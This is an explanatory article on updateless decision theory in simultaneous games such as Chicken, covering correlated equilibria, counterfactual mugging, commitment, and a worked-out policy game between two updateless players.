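# Simultaneous games between agents that use updateless decision theory

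## Chicken and the idea of choosing without updating

Chicken is a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to go straight or swerve. The name comes from a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Game theorists apply it to any conflict in which each side wants the other to yield and both do worst if neither does.

In most accounts of rational choice, an agent revises its beliefs based on what it learns, then picks the best action given those revised beliefs. An updateless agent instead picks the whole plan of action that is best according to its initial beliefs, and it keeps to that plan whatever it later learns, including what it learns about its opponent. The advantage of doing this is easy to calculate in some problems with a single agent. It is much less settled when two agents may each be able to predict the other. Chicken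 is a simple example of this difficulty, with only four possible outcomes.

### The game and its equilibria

In each cell, the first number is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

| | Straight | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| **Straight** | 0, 0 | 7, 2 |
| **Swerve** | 2, 7 | 6, 6 |

A player who knows its opponent will go straight should swerve, which yields 2 rather than 0. If it knows the opponent will swerve, it should go straight, which yields 7 rather than 6. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Chicken has two Nash equilibria in pure strategies, which are strategies without randomising. In each, one player goes straight and the other swerves. Mutual swerving yields the largest total, 12, but is not an equilibrium because either player could raise its payoff from 6 to 7 by going straight.

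In a third equilibrium, both players randomise. If the opponent goes straight with probability p, the expected payoff is 7(1 − p) for going straight and 2p + 6(1 − p), or 6 − 4p, for swerving. A player will randomise only if these are equal, which happens when p is 1/3. Each player therefore goes straight with probability 1/3 and has an expected payoff of 14/3, about 4.67. They crash with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. The same calculation shows that a player unsure of its opponent does better by going straight if the chance that the other goes straight is below 1/3, and by swerving if it is above.

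Players can do better than this with outside help. A third party draws one of three equally likely cards. One card is for both players to swerve, and each of the others is for one player to go straight and the other to swerve. Each player hears only its own instruction. A player told to go straight knows that the other will swerve, so going straight earns it 7 and swerving would earn it 6. A player told to swerve knows that the other is equally likely to go straight or swerve, so swerving is worth 4 on average and going straight 3.5. Both therefore do best to obey. This is a correlated equilibrium, a pattern of play guided by possibly related private signals, in which each player does best to follow its own signal. Every outcome except the crash has probability 1/3, which gives each player an average payoff of (7 + 2 + 6)/3 = 5. If the third party draws the card for mutual swerving half the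 time and each of the others a quarter of the time, the average rises to 5.25, and no correlated equilibrium of this game gives the two players a higher total. Robert Aumann introduced the concept in 1974 and later proved that rational players who start from the same beliefs will play some correlated equilibrium.

The payoff table doesn't determine which equilibrium to expect. In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz observes that either action is defensible given suitable beliefs about the opponent, which leaves a puzzle about where those beliefs could come from. The outcome is clear if Bob is insane and will go straight no matter what. An opponent who knows this and maximises expected payoff will swerve, and Bob will win. Schwarz mentions Cold War rumours that the CIA leaked false reports of an alcoholic American president while the KGB forged medical records to make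 Brezhnev look senile, each side hoping to gain an advantage by seeming unable to back down.

### Counterfactual mugging

Bob's advantage comes from a disposition, fixed before the game and visible to the other player. Once dispositions can pay in this way, it becomes natural to choose among them directly, and the standard illustration of how to do so needs only one player. Vladimir Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, imagined a scrupulously honest predictor called Omega, which tosses a fair coin. In a version with smaller stakes, Omega asks the agent for 100 if the coin lands heads. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent 1,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the 100 on heads. The agent first hears of all this when the coin has already landed heads. (Nesov had the faces the other way round and a prize of 10,000.)

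Paying seems foolish at that point, because the agent can no longer win the 1,000 and gets nothing for its 100. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying on heads has an expected gain of 450, since the agent loses 100 half the time and gains 1,000 half the time, while a policy of refusing gains nothing. Anyone who heard of the arrangement in advance would therefore sign a binding promise to pay if they could.

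A *policy* is a plan that specifies an action for every piece of information the agent might receive. A *prior* is the set of probabilities an agent holds before it receives any information about the case at hand, here one half for heads and one half for tails. An updateless agent follows the policy with the highest expected payoff under its prior, even when its present information favours another action. It therefore pays after seeing heads, even though it never signed an agreement to do so.

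Omega does not have to be a perfect predictor. If it predicts correctly with probability q, whichever policy the agent has, then paying is worth 500q − 50 and refusing is worth 500(1 − q), so paying is better when q is above 0.55.

The prior matters much more. A reader of Nesov's post proposed No-mega, which rewards exactly those agents who would have refused Omega. Suppose No-mega also pays 1,000, and the agent's prior gives probability p to meeting No-mega and 1 − p to meeting Omega. The expected value of paying Omega is then 450(1 − p), and that of refusing is 1,000p. Paying is better only if p is below 9/29, or about 31 percent, a threshold that another commenter calculated for the same ten-to-one stakes. An updateless agent whose prior put 40 percent on No-mega would refuse Omega, even after learning that it had met Omega and not No-mega. An updateless agent therefore doesn't always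 pay, because its choice depends on its prior, and a strange prior can lead to a strange choice.

### Where the idea comes from

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong. *Timeline of decision theory*, a chronology of the field, dates the post to August of that year, five months after Nesov's puzzle, and notes that it did not yet use the term "updateless decision theory". Dai described the agent as a program S that receives an input X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output. For each possible output, the agent works out what would follow if S returned it on input X, in every program that runs S or something logically equivalent to S. It then returns the output with the best consequences, weighted by how much it cares about each of those programs. It never sets the probability of some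 possible worlds to zero and rescales the rest, as updating on evidence ordinarily requires. The calculation includes Omega's prediction because Omega has to work out what S would do on heads, so changing the output of S changes the prediction too.

Dai's first version selected an output for the input at hand. A revision of February 2010 moved the choice up to whole policies, and McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the procedure in a compact form. For every possible mapping f from inputs to outputs, the agent computes

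EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E),

where the sum runs over possible histories E, U(E) is the value of a history, and M(f, E) is the weight the agent gives to that history on the supposition that it implements f. It finds the mapping f* with the highest total. When an input X arrives, it returns f*(X). All the optimising happens before any input comes in, and an agent that remembers f* never has to calculate an expected payoff again.

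In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) developed a closely related theory for philosophers and listed Dai among its forerunners. An agent that follows this theory treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function. It chooses the output that would have the best results wherever that function is computed, including inside a predictor's model of the agent. The paper's formulas rank single actions, but Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version that ranks policies. They add that the difference matters in some dilemmas with several agents, though in none that the paper discusses.

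*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) breaks functional decision theory into two parts. The first is updatelessness, which means that the agent ranks decision rules without conditioning on what it has observed, whereas an updating agent ranks actions and does condition. The second is a logical notion of causation, under which changing what an algorithm does also changes what every copy of it does. An agent can have either part without the other. An updateless agent that uses ordinary physical causation still pays Omega, because the prediction depends on its policy, but it does not think its own choice determines what an identical twin will do.

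### Learning, and letting an action depend on it

An updateless agent can still use the information it receives, despite what the name may suggest. Dai's second example illustrates this. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Someone draws them out one at a time, and before each draw the agent must state a probability that the ball will be red, scoring better the more weight it puts on the true colour. The best policy is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, which is 1/2 at the start, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two. An agent that used its prior to choose a policy before the first draw would pick this one, and would then behave exactly like an agent that updated on every ball.

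In a 2024 online exchange, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to Martín Soto's description, written for lay readers, of updateless agents as scared to learn more than they already knew. Yudkowsky replied that for an updateless agent, learning just is reacting to new information in the way its past self would have wanted in that branch of possibility, and that such an agent should never need to stay ignorant of anything. Soto agreed, conceding that he had perhaps unfairly caricatured the idea in places. He restated his position: the agent decides in advance, from its prior, whether a future action will depend on a future piece of information, and sometimes it decides against. An updateless agent therefore doesn't need to avoid learning the information, only to keep its action from depending on it.

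If anything, ordinary agents, which update on what they see, are the ones with reason to avoid information. In one variant of Newcomb's problem, a predictor who is right 99 percent of the time puts a million in a glass box only if it expects the agent, on seeing the million, to leave behind another thousand that is also visible. An agent that updates would take the thousand even after seeing the million, so the predictor almost always leaves the box empty. MacDermott and colleagues calculate that this agent wins about 11,000 on average, compared with 990,010 for an agent that could commit beforehand. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an evidential decision theorist, who judges an action by how good the news of it would be, would pay to be blindfolded, while an agent using their functional decision theory would not.

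Soto still had a larger worry. Letting an action depend on information about an opponent helps an agent respond well in some situations but exposes it to exploitation in others, and he argued that no rule for choosing which dependence to allow is good for every prior. This trade-off drives commitment races, in which each player hurries to commit before it learns what the other has done.

### Why a simultaneous game raises the question

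In Chicken, neither player sees the other's move, so if the game is specified only by a table of actions, there is nothing to update on. MacDermott and colleagues note that writing a game this way amounts to stipulating that each player makes a single decision that depends on no observation. A policy is then just an action, and it makes no difference whether the agent updates.

But players usually know something about each other. They may have reputations, have watched each other in earlier games, or be able to reconstruct each other's reasoning. Schwarz argues that even the textbook prediction that players will end up in a game's only Nash equilibrium seems to assume that they can reconstruct each other's reasoning. If the players are programs, one may also be able to read the other's source code. A policy can take any such knowledge as input, which lets one player's choice respond to the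 other's without either player observing the other's move.

In the simplest case, a player receives a prediction that the other will either go straight or swerve. The player has four possible policies: go straight regardless, swerve regardless, copy the predicted action, or do the opposite. Doing the opposite is always the best reply in Chicken. A *responding agent* picks the best reply to what it knows of the other player's choice, so it follows this last policy.

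If both players could predict each other's actions perfectly, some pairings of the four policies would have more than one consistent outcome and others would have none. When two responding agents play each other, either one could go straight while the other swerves, and their policies don't determine which. When a responding agent plays against one that copies what it predicts, no outcome is consistent, because their actions would have to be both different and the same. MacDermott and colleagues find the same circularity in the glass-box puzzle, where an agent could falsify a prediction of its action by resolving to take the thousand exactly when it sees the million. They avoid it by letting a prediction depend on the agent's decision rule, which gives the action it would take on each observation, rather than on the action it finally takes.

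In Chicken, this means that a player primarily learns its opponent's policy. A player who learns that its opponent goes straight regardless knows the opponent's move, while one who learns that its opponent is a responding agent knows that its own policy will determine that move. A responding agent that learns its opponent will go straight swerves and gets 2. An updateless agent may learn the same thing and still go straight into a crash, if its prior held that enough opponents would foresee this and swerve.

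## An updateless player against one that responds

Suppose one player in Chicken will go straight whatever it learns, and the other is a responding agent that knows this. The responding agent swerves and gets 2, and the committed player gets 7. Since 7 is the highest payoff in the table, an updateless agent that expects to meet only opponents of this kind can't do better than committing to go straight.

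The better-informed player gets the lower payoff. In the mixed equilibrium, where neither player knows the other's choice, each has an expected payoff of 14/3. Compared with that, the responding agent's knowledge lowers its own payoff by 8/3 and raises its opponent's by 7/3.

That knowledge would be useful if the opponent ignored it. Against an opponent that still went straight a third of the time, a player who could see each move in advance would get 2 a third of the time and 7 otherwise, for an average of 16/3, or about 5.33. The responding agent does badly because its opponent knows it will respond and chooses a policy accordingly.

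Game theorists study a similar arrangement in Stackelberg games, where a leader chooses a strategy first and a follower replies to it. In Chicken, knowing the other player's policy has the same effect as seeing its move. A responding agent swerves whenever the chance that the other goes straight is above 1/3, so the leader could also make it swerve by visibly committing to go straight at random slightly more than a third of the time. The leader would then average about 6.33 and the follower about 4.67, which is what the follower gets with no information at all. If the leader instead goes straight every time, it gains a further 2/3 and the follower loses 8/3.

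### When knowing more makes a player worse off

Free information can lower a player's expected payoff in a game, but not in a decision that involves no other player, because there the decision maker can always ignore it. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of first-mover advantage, where seeing the first player's move hurts the second player, and asks what properties of a game give information a negative value for a particular player. *Information geometry of noncooperative games* (2013) also asks whether information can have a negative value for every player at once. It approaches the problem by extending marginal utility, the value of a little more of some good, to the parameters that specify a game.

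In Chicken, the committed player gains from the other player's knowledge, but the following example shows that such knowledge can leave both players worse off. The world has two equally likely states. In the first, the payoffs are as follows, with the row player's listed first.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 2 | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |
| **Bottom** | 6, 6 | 0, 0 | 0, 9 |

In the second state, the Middle and Right columns trade places. If neither player knows the state, Middle and Right each give the column player an average of 1.5 against Top and 4.5 against Bottom, while Left gives 2 and 6. The column player therefore chooses Left, the row player replies with Bottom, and both get 6.

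Now suppose the column player learns the state and the row player knows this. Whatever the row player does, the column player's best move is Right in the first state and Middle in the second. Bottom would then give the row player nothing, so it plays Top, and both get 3. The column player would like to promise to ignore what it has learned, but a responding agent can't keep that promise. An updateless column player can keep it by playing Left in both states, and if the row player knows this policy, the column player gets its 6 back.

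### Aumann's theorem

These examples need a model that can represent what players know about each other. Aumann supplied one in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987), where he tried to reconcile two views of games. One is that a rational player assigns probabilities to everything, including the other players' actions, and picks the best action given them. The other is that players end up in an equilibrium. Aumann argued that the first leads to the second if the equilibrium is a correlated one.

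His model has a finite set of possible worlds. Each world specifies everything any player might be unsure about, including the action each player takes. Each player has a prior over the worlds and an information partition, which divides the worlds into cells. A player knows which cell contains the actual world, but not which world in that cell it is.

The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- All players have the same prior, so they differ in their beliefs only because they have received different information.
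- Each player is rational in every world, which means that its action has the highest expected payoff given its cell. Aumann shows that this is equivalent to common knowledge of rationality, where everyone knows that all players are rational, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.
- Each player knows its own action, so the action is the same in every world of a cell.

Under these assumptions, the players' actions form a correlated equilibrium. The proof is short. Let P be a cell of one player, h its payoff, s its action there and o the other player's action, which may vary within the cell. Rationality means that

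E(h(s, o) | P) ≥ E(h(a, o) | P)

for every alternative action a. Now take any rule for disobeying one's own signal, such as "swerve whenever the signal is to go straight". The player's action is constant within a cell, so the rule also prescribes a single action there, and the inequality shows that following the rule wouldn't pay. Weighting the cells by their probabilities and adding them up shows that it wouldn't pay overall either, which is the definition of a correlated equilibrium.

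Aumann illustrates correlated equilibrium with a game of Chicken that has the payoffs used here, and with the equilibrium that gives each player an expected payoff of 5. The three cards become three worlds, each with probability 1/3. A player told to swerve has a cell of two worlds, and a player told to go straight has a cell of one.

Frahm (2016), in *Cognizance vs. Ignorance in Aumann's Model of Strategic Conflict*, disputes the conclusion that correlated equilibrium is an unavoidable consequence of rationality in Aumann's model. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof of Proposition 3.11* presents the theorem, rationality alone gives a correlated equilibrium in which the players may disagree about the probabilities, and the common prior makes the equilibrium objective.

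The committed player's win is compatible with the theorem, because one player going straight while the other swerves is a Nash equilibrium, and every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium. But the theorem also allows the reverse outcome, in which the first player swerves and the second goes straight. The inequality above compares the player's actions while holding the other player's action o fixed in each world, so it doesn't account for what the opponent would have done had it known that the player was different.

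Aumann considers a player who can irrevocably commit to a randomised strategy. He treats the commitment as one more action and notes that adding it leaves the set of possible outcomes unchanged. The case is different if the opponent can detect the commitment, because the opponent's action can then depend on it.

### Adding policies to the model

A LessWrong post extends Aumann's model to cover this dependence. It first drops the assumption that players know their own actions, and shows that this allows too many outcomes. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, there could be three equally likely worlds in which player 1 plays rock, paper and scissors, and player 2 plays paper, scissors and rock, respectively. With no information about which world they are in, each player thinks the other's three actions are equally likely, so no action looks better than another. Yet player 2 wins in every world.

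To exclude such coincidences, the paper requires the players' actions to be independent given their information. Player 2 can still win every time if its cells reveal player 1's action, but now it wins because it has that information. The result is still not a correlated equilibrium, because player 1 would want to change its action if it knew what that action was.

Each player then has a *type*, which is a policy that assigns an action to each cell of its partition. A player's *transparency function* takes the other player's type and returns either the player's own cell or probabilities over its cells. If both transparency functions return definite cells, the two types determine what each player learns and does. Because information depends on types rather than on final actions, the circular predictions described earlier can't arise.

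Two kinds of player differ in what they hold fixed when they compare their options:

- An evidential player in cell P takes an action a that maximises E(h | P, it takes a). It uses its information, and it also treats its own action as evidence about the other player.
- An updateless player has a type t that maximises E(h | it has type t). Its cell P doesn't appear in the formula.

The author adds a consistency condition under which a player's information tells it nothing about its own type.

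In the post's version of Chicken, each player learns only whether the other is the type that always goes straight. One player is very likely to be updateless. Whatever the other player learns, it is very likely to be either an evidential player or a causal one, which compares actions as Aumann's players do. The author claims that, with probability close to 1, the updateless player goes straight and the other swerves.

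The post doesn't prove this, but it can be proved for the payoffs used here. If the updateless player had the committed type, its opponent would learn this and know that the player will go straight no matter what. The opponent would get 2 by swerving and 0 by going straight, so if it chooses rationally with probability at least p, the committed type averages at least 7p. By definition, the updateless player's actual type averages at least as much. A win is worth 7 and every other outcome at most 6, so a player that averages at least 7p must win with probability at least 7p − 6. When p is 0.99, that is 0.93, or about 0.92 after allowing for a 1 percent chance that the player isn't updateless.

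### Policies with probability zero

That proof relies on the committed type having positive probability. The expected payoff given a type is the probability-weighted sum of payoffs over the worlds in which the player has that type, divided by the total probability of those worlds. If that total is zero, the expected payoff is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

Suppose the prior makes it certain that one player always swerves and the other always goes straight. The swerving player has no other type with a defined payoff to compare with its own, so it satisfies the definition of an updateless player, even though it gets 2 and might have won 7 by committing. The definition doesn't exclude this mistake because the prior gives the better policy probability zero. The evidential definition has the same gap, since its formula gives no value for swerving if an evidential player is certain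 to go straight on learning of a commitment.

Soares and Fallenstein discuss this difficulty in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014). If a deterministic agent has an accurate enough description of itself, every action it won't take has probability zero. One could give each action a small probability, but then the reason the agent takes a rare action may distort that action's value. They imagine an agent that takes the best action only if cosmic rays have hit it. Conditional on taking that action, the agent would conclude that it was damaged and would pay a significant sum to be reset, so the best action could look bad.

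A similar problem arises when proof replaces probability. Soares and Fallenstein describe an updateless algorithm that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and looks for a policy that provably leads to each. In logic, a false statement implies anything. So if the algorithm is evaluating another program and can prove that that program won't choose some policy, it can also prove that choosing that policy would lead to the best outcome. They note that this doesn't happen when the algorithm evaluates itself, but they consider it an unsolved problem to determine what would follow if a program returned something it doesn't return.

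The LessWrong post illustrates the difficulty with the Prisoner's Dilemma. With the payoffs used by Soares and Fallenstein, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector gets 3 against a cooperator, who gets 0. In the post's version, players learn only whether the other player is a conditional cooperator. A conditional cooperator cooperates if it learns that the other player is one too, and defects otherwise.

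The author claims that two evidential players will cooperate if each is sufficiently likely to be evidential whatever it learns. For updateless players, the author concedes that a similar condition isn't enough. A single example shows why, and it also casts doubt on the claim about evidential players. Let each player's type be independent of the other's, with these probabilities:

| Type | Probability | Expected payoff |
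|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 96% | 1.06 |
| Always cooperates | 2% | 0.06 |
| Conditional cooperator | 1% | 1.05 |
| Contrarian: defects against conditional cooperators, cooperates with others | 1% | 0.07 |

A player that always defects is updateless, because that policy has the highest expected payoff. It is also evidential, because defecting is better whether or not it learns that the other is a conditional cooperator. If it does learn this, a player that cooperates is twice as likely to be an unconditional cooperator as a conditional one. Cooperating therefore earns 2 with probability 1/3 and nothing otherwise, an average of 0.67, while defecting earns 1. If it learns that the other is not a conditional cooperator, defecting is also better. Both players will probably defect, and reducing the probabilities of the three rare types in proportion preserves the result and can bring the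 probability of defection arbitrarily close to 1. As worded, the claim about evidential players therefore seems to need a further assumption about which rare types are more common.

For updateless players the author proposes such an assumption, borrowed from the physics of heat. The probability of type t is

P(t) = exp(λE(h | t)) / Σ exp(λE(h | t′)),

where the sum runs over all types t′ and λ is a positive number. Every type now has a positive probability, but costly types are rarer, and increasingly so as λ grows. At the payoffs in the table, a λ of 10 would make conditional cooperators about 18,000 times as common as contrarians. Contrarians are what made always defecting worthwhile, and without them conditional cooperation pays better. The author asserts, again without proof, that a large enough λ guarantees cooperation between updateless players.

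The formula is circular because each player's expected payoffs depend on the probabilities of the other's types. When the types are independent, a standard fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of probabilities satisfies the formula for both players. But the rule is an extra assumption about how players make mistakes, and the definition of an updateless player doesn't require it.

### The number-writing game

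An updateless player can also lose. Soares and Fallenstein repeat an example that Vladimir Slepnev described in 2011. A human and an updateless agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player is paid the number it wrote. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The agent can simulate the human completely, while the human knows only that the agent is a very good predictor.

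The human reasons that if she writes 9, the agent will foresee it and write 1, because any larger number would get it nothing. So she writes 9. The agent's proof-searching algorithm can establish by simulation that she will, so it finds no policy that provably earns more than 1. It finds a proof that writing 1 earns 1, and it writes 1. The human couldn't safely write 10, because the agent would then get nothing whatever it wrote and would have no reason to write 0.

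Every pair of numbers that adds up to 10 is a Nash equilibrium of this game. Because the agent can simulate the human, it ends up in the equilibrium that gives it the smallest payoff above zero. Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that greater predictive power can harm an agent, and compare the human's position to a first-mover advantage.

Gram_Stone's forum post *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a smaller version of the game. A commenter objected that the human is also a perfect predictor, since she correctly foresees the agent's reply. Gram_Stone answered that the two predict in different ways. The agent runs the human's reasoning in full, while the human draws a general conclusion from the agent's ability to do so. Her conclusion doesn't depend on the details of the agent's program, so the agent can't change her number by having a different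 program.

Another commenter asked why the agent doesn't become one that always writes 9. That would help only if enough humans learned of the policy and responded to it. Suppose a fraction r of the humans the agent might meet would learn of it and write 1, while the rest would write 9 regardless. Always writing 9 earns the agent 9r on average. Giving the best reply earns it 1, because every human who knows it will do this writes 9. An agent that chose its policy from its prior would therefore always write 9 if r were above 1/9, even though it would get nothing from the humans who also write 9. In Slepnev's story r is zero, so the updateless agent is the one that responds, and it writes 1.

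The number game is closely related to Gary Drescher's puzzle Agent Simulates Predictor. In the standard form of Newcomb's problem, the box that may hold a million is opaque, and the predictor fills it only if it expects the agent to leave the visible 1,000 behind. In Drescher's version, the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. It can simulate the predictor, find out what is in the box and treat the contents as settled, so it seems to lose nothing by taking the extra 1,000. The predictor can't simulate the agent, but it can work out in general terms that such an agent will reason this way, so it leaves the box empty. A weaker agent that couldn't run the simulation might have taken only the opaque box and won the million.

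The agent can't solve this by ignoring an observation, because it worked out the simulation's result by reasoning. To avoid the trap, it would have to choose its policy from a state of *logical uncertainty* (uncertainty about what follows from facts it already has) and then keep its action from depending on that result. A formal version discussed in *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* shows how hard it is to say what the agent should conclude. The agent proves that taking only the closed box would pay nothing, and fails to prove that it would pay a million. One could defend taking both boxes there, since the agent doesn't know that the predictor's system of logic is consistent, but the post still describes the one-sided result as worrying.

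### What the advantage depends on

Commitment works only if the opponent can tell that a player has committed. Suppose the opponent correctly predicts with probability q whether the player will go straight or swerve, and does the opposite of what it predicts. Going straight earns an average of 7q, and swerving earns 2q + 6(1 − q), or 6 − 4q. Going straight is better when q is above 6/11, or about 55 percent. In Gram_Stone's version of the number game, which allows only numbers from 0 to 3, the threshold for writing 2 rather than 1 is 50 percent. It is lower because a player who writes 1 gains nothing extra when the other also writes 1, whereas in Chicken a swerving player does better if the other swerves too.

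The option of seeing the other player's move before choosing is a handicap only if the other player can also count on its being used. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer analyse games in which one player can pay to simulate the other. Suppose that in Chicken, player A can pay 0.1 to see player B's move before choosing its own, and B can't tell whether A has paid. In one equilibrium, A looks with probability 2/7 and otherwise goes straight without looking, while B goes straight only 5 percent of the time. B averages 2 whether it swerves or goes straight, since going straight gets it 7 if A looked and nothing otherwise. A averages 6.65, so having the option needn't be a handicap. The option doesn't guarantee A an advantage either, because in another equilibrium A swerves without looking and gets 2.

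Finally, the opponent has to respond by swerving. If it swerves with probability r on learning of the commitment, committing is worth 7r. This beats the 2 from yielding when r is above 2/7, the 14/3 of the mixed equilibrium when r is above 2/3, and the payoff from both swerving when r is above 6/7. Commenters on Gram_Stone's post observed that a rock on the accelerator beats any intelligent driver at Chicken, and that a perfect predictor who plays the game loses. Both remarks assume a driver who would rather swerve than die, so the rock gains nothing against a second rock.

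Real opponents may not give the best reply to an agent's policy. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies settings in which outcomes depend directly on an agent's policy, without assuming that others respond optimally. Its main example is traffic. If other drivers know that self-driving cars rarely take risks, they may cut in front of them more often, and the paper cites reports of people bullying timid cars in this way. Building a bolder car might not solve the problem. Bell and colleagues point out that most people probably don't reason rationally about rare and serious events such as crashes, and that they work from simplified ideas of how the cars behave. A car whose policy relied on everyone else swerving could therefore crash.

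They also show that a common kind of learning algorithm, which estimates the value of each action from experience, can settle only on a *ratifiable* policy, meaning one whose actions are all best given how others respond to that policy. In Chicken against an opponent that sees the policy and gives the best reply, always going straight is ratifiable, because the opponent swerves and going straight then gets 7 while swerving gets 6. Always swerving is also ratifiable, because the opponent goes straight and swerving then gets 2 while going straight gets 0. An agent that had settled into swerving would crash every time it tried going straight, as long as it tried this too rarely to change how the opponent saw it. It would have to compare whole policies to discover that committing to going straight does better.

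An updateless agent makes that comparison from its prior and needs to know how the other player would react to each policy. *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* describes the theory as a method for a single decision maker, which has to treat any other players as robots. A responding agent suits this treatment well because it follows the same rule whichever policy it faces.

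## Two updateless players

A second updateless player is harder to treat as a robot. It also chooses its policy from its prior, and its best policy depends on which policy it expects the first player to choose. If each expects the other to respond to its policy by swerving, both commit to going straight and they crash.

When two agents that use updateless decision theory (UDT) both choose policies, they are back in a simultaneous game, with policies as the moves. Abram Demski argues in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019) that this is a fault in the whole idea of UDT, and that working out the details won't fix it.

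### The option of moving first

An updateless agent facing a responding agent has in effect decided first, even if the two act at the same time. Demski describes this order using *logical time*, an informal idea in which one decision is later than another if it depends on working out the other. His earlier post *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (2018) gives the example of a chess player who imagines the game after a bishop move, sees a loss, and plays something else. The real game is logically later than the imagined one.

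He then claims that an updateless agent wants the option of moving first in every game. Moving first can be a mistake, since a player who reveals its move in rock-paper-scissors loses. But having the option does no harm, because an agent that decides early can decide to wait. To use the option well, the agent has to know how the other player would react to each policy it might choose.

Two agents can't both choose a policy knowing how the other will react to it, because the one that reacts has to decide later. If both refuse to react, each chooses without knowing the other's choice. Demski compares this to having everyone write down a decision at the same time without seeing anyone else's, which he considers a bad way to coordinate.

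Other agents sometimes have to decide simultaneously too, but they can use experience to guess what the other player will do. According to Demski, an updateless agent has given up using experience this way, so it is worse at telling which equilibrium it is in. It also has more options to compare. With two actions and one yes-or-no fact about its opponent, it has four possible policies, and with three such facts it has 256. Because it wants to commit before the other player does, it has less time to compare them.

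The point about experience is the weakest part of this argument, because an updateless agent doesn't have to start out ignorant. If its designers had watched thousands of games of Chicken, they could give it a prior that reflected those games, and it would choose its policy with as much information as anyone. But the two players' priors also have to fit together, and Demski sees no reason to expect this of agents who formed theirs separately. Martín Soto likewise writes in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) that he has read no convincing argument that most superintelligent systems would converge on beliefs that let them coordinate well. Demski still recommends being updateless about ordinary facts, such as how a coin landed. His doubts are about logical facts, which include what another player's program will do.

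### The smallest policy game

For the payoffs used here, one can work out a small policy game completely. Suppose each player learns a single fact about the other, namely whether it is committed to going straight no matter what. There are then four policies:

- *Always straight*: go straight whatever the other's policy. This is the committed player.
- *Punish*: go straight against a committed player, and otherwise swerve.
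- *Yield*: swerve against a committed player, and otherwise go straight.
- *Always swerve*: swerve whatever the other's policy.

Each pair of policies determines both actions, which gives the following payoffs, with the row player's first.

| | Always straight | Punish | Yield | Always swerve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always straight** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 7, 2 | 7, 2 |
| **Punish** | 0, 0 | 6, 6 | 2, 7 | 6, 6 |
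| **Yield** | 2, 7 | 7, 2 | 0, 0 | 7, 2 |
| **Always swerve** | 2, 7 | 6, 6 | 2, 7 | 6, 6 |

The four corner cells are the original game of Chicken. The one surprising result in the other cells is that two players who both yield will crash, because each learns that the other isn't committed and so goes straight.

In every pure equilibrium, one player always goes straight and the other either yields or always swerves. The committed player gets 7 and the other gets 2. Either player could be the committed one, so there are four such equilibria, and nothing in the table favours one player over the other. If both always go straight, they crash. They also crash if both yield, but they get 6 each if both always swerve.

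Players who reason in the same way and have no means of telling their roles apart might be expected to use the same strategy. To find the equilibria in which they do, let a, p, y and w be the probabilities of always straight, punish, yield and always swerve. The expected payoffs are:

- Always straight: 7(y + w)
- Punish: 6(p + w) + 2y
- Yield: 2a + 7(p + w)
- Always swerve: 2a + 6(p + w) + 2y

Always swerving earns 2a more than punishing, so if a is positive, nobody punishes and p is zero. Making the other three payoffs equal then requires w = 2y and a = 7y/2, which gives weights of 7/13 for always straight, 2/13 for yield and 4/13 for always swerve. Each player's average payoff is 42/13, or about 3.23. The players crash if both always go straight, which has probability 49/169, or if both yield, which has probability 4/169. The total probability of a crash is 53/169, or about 31 percent.

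In the mixed equilibrium of the original game, each player averages 14/3 and they crash one time in nine. When both can commit and detect commitment, each averages about 1.44 less and they crash nearly three times as often. A single updateless player gains from the same abilities when it faces a responding agent.

In the remaining symmetric equilibria, no player commits. Yield has probability 1/3, and punish and always swerve share the other 2/3. Each player averages 14/3. Players go straight a third of the time, as in the original mixed equilibrium, because a yielding player goes straight against anyone who isn't committed. A player who committed would earn 7(1/3 + w), where w is the probability of always swerve. Committing is no improvement on 14/3 if w is at most 1/3, so punish must have probability at least 1/3.

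### Why nobody would choose to punish

The better equilibria depend on punishers, but always swerving *weakly dominates* punishing. Always swerving does equally well against three of the policies and better against the committed player, where it gets 2 and the punisher gets 0. A player who puts even a 1 percent chance on meeting a committed opponent expects to get 0.02 less by punishing than by always swerving, with no gain against the other policies to offset the loss.

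Threats are usually a problem because people don't want to carry them out when the time comes. An updateless player would carry them out. If its policy were to punish, it would drive straight into a committed opponent. But it has no reason to adopt that policy, because a threat is useful only if it changes what the other player does, and here the other player chooses its policy without observing the first player's.

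Even a visible threat would achieve little in this game. The best reply to a known punisher is to yield. Because the punisher isn't committed, the yielding player goes straight and gets 7, while the punisher gets 2. Punishment deters players from committing but doesn't stop them from going straight. A policy that could depend on the other player's whole policy might do better, because it could punish yielding players too.

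Game theorists often discard equilibria that wouldn't survive a small probability of mistakes. If players have a small chance of choosing any policy by mistake, no player deliberately punishes, and the only symmetric equilibrium left is the one with a 31 percent crash rate.

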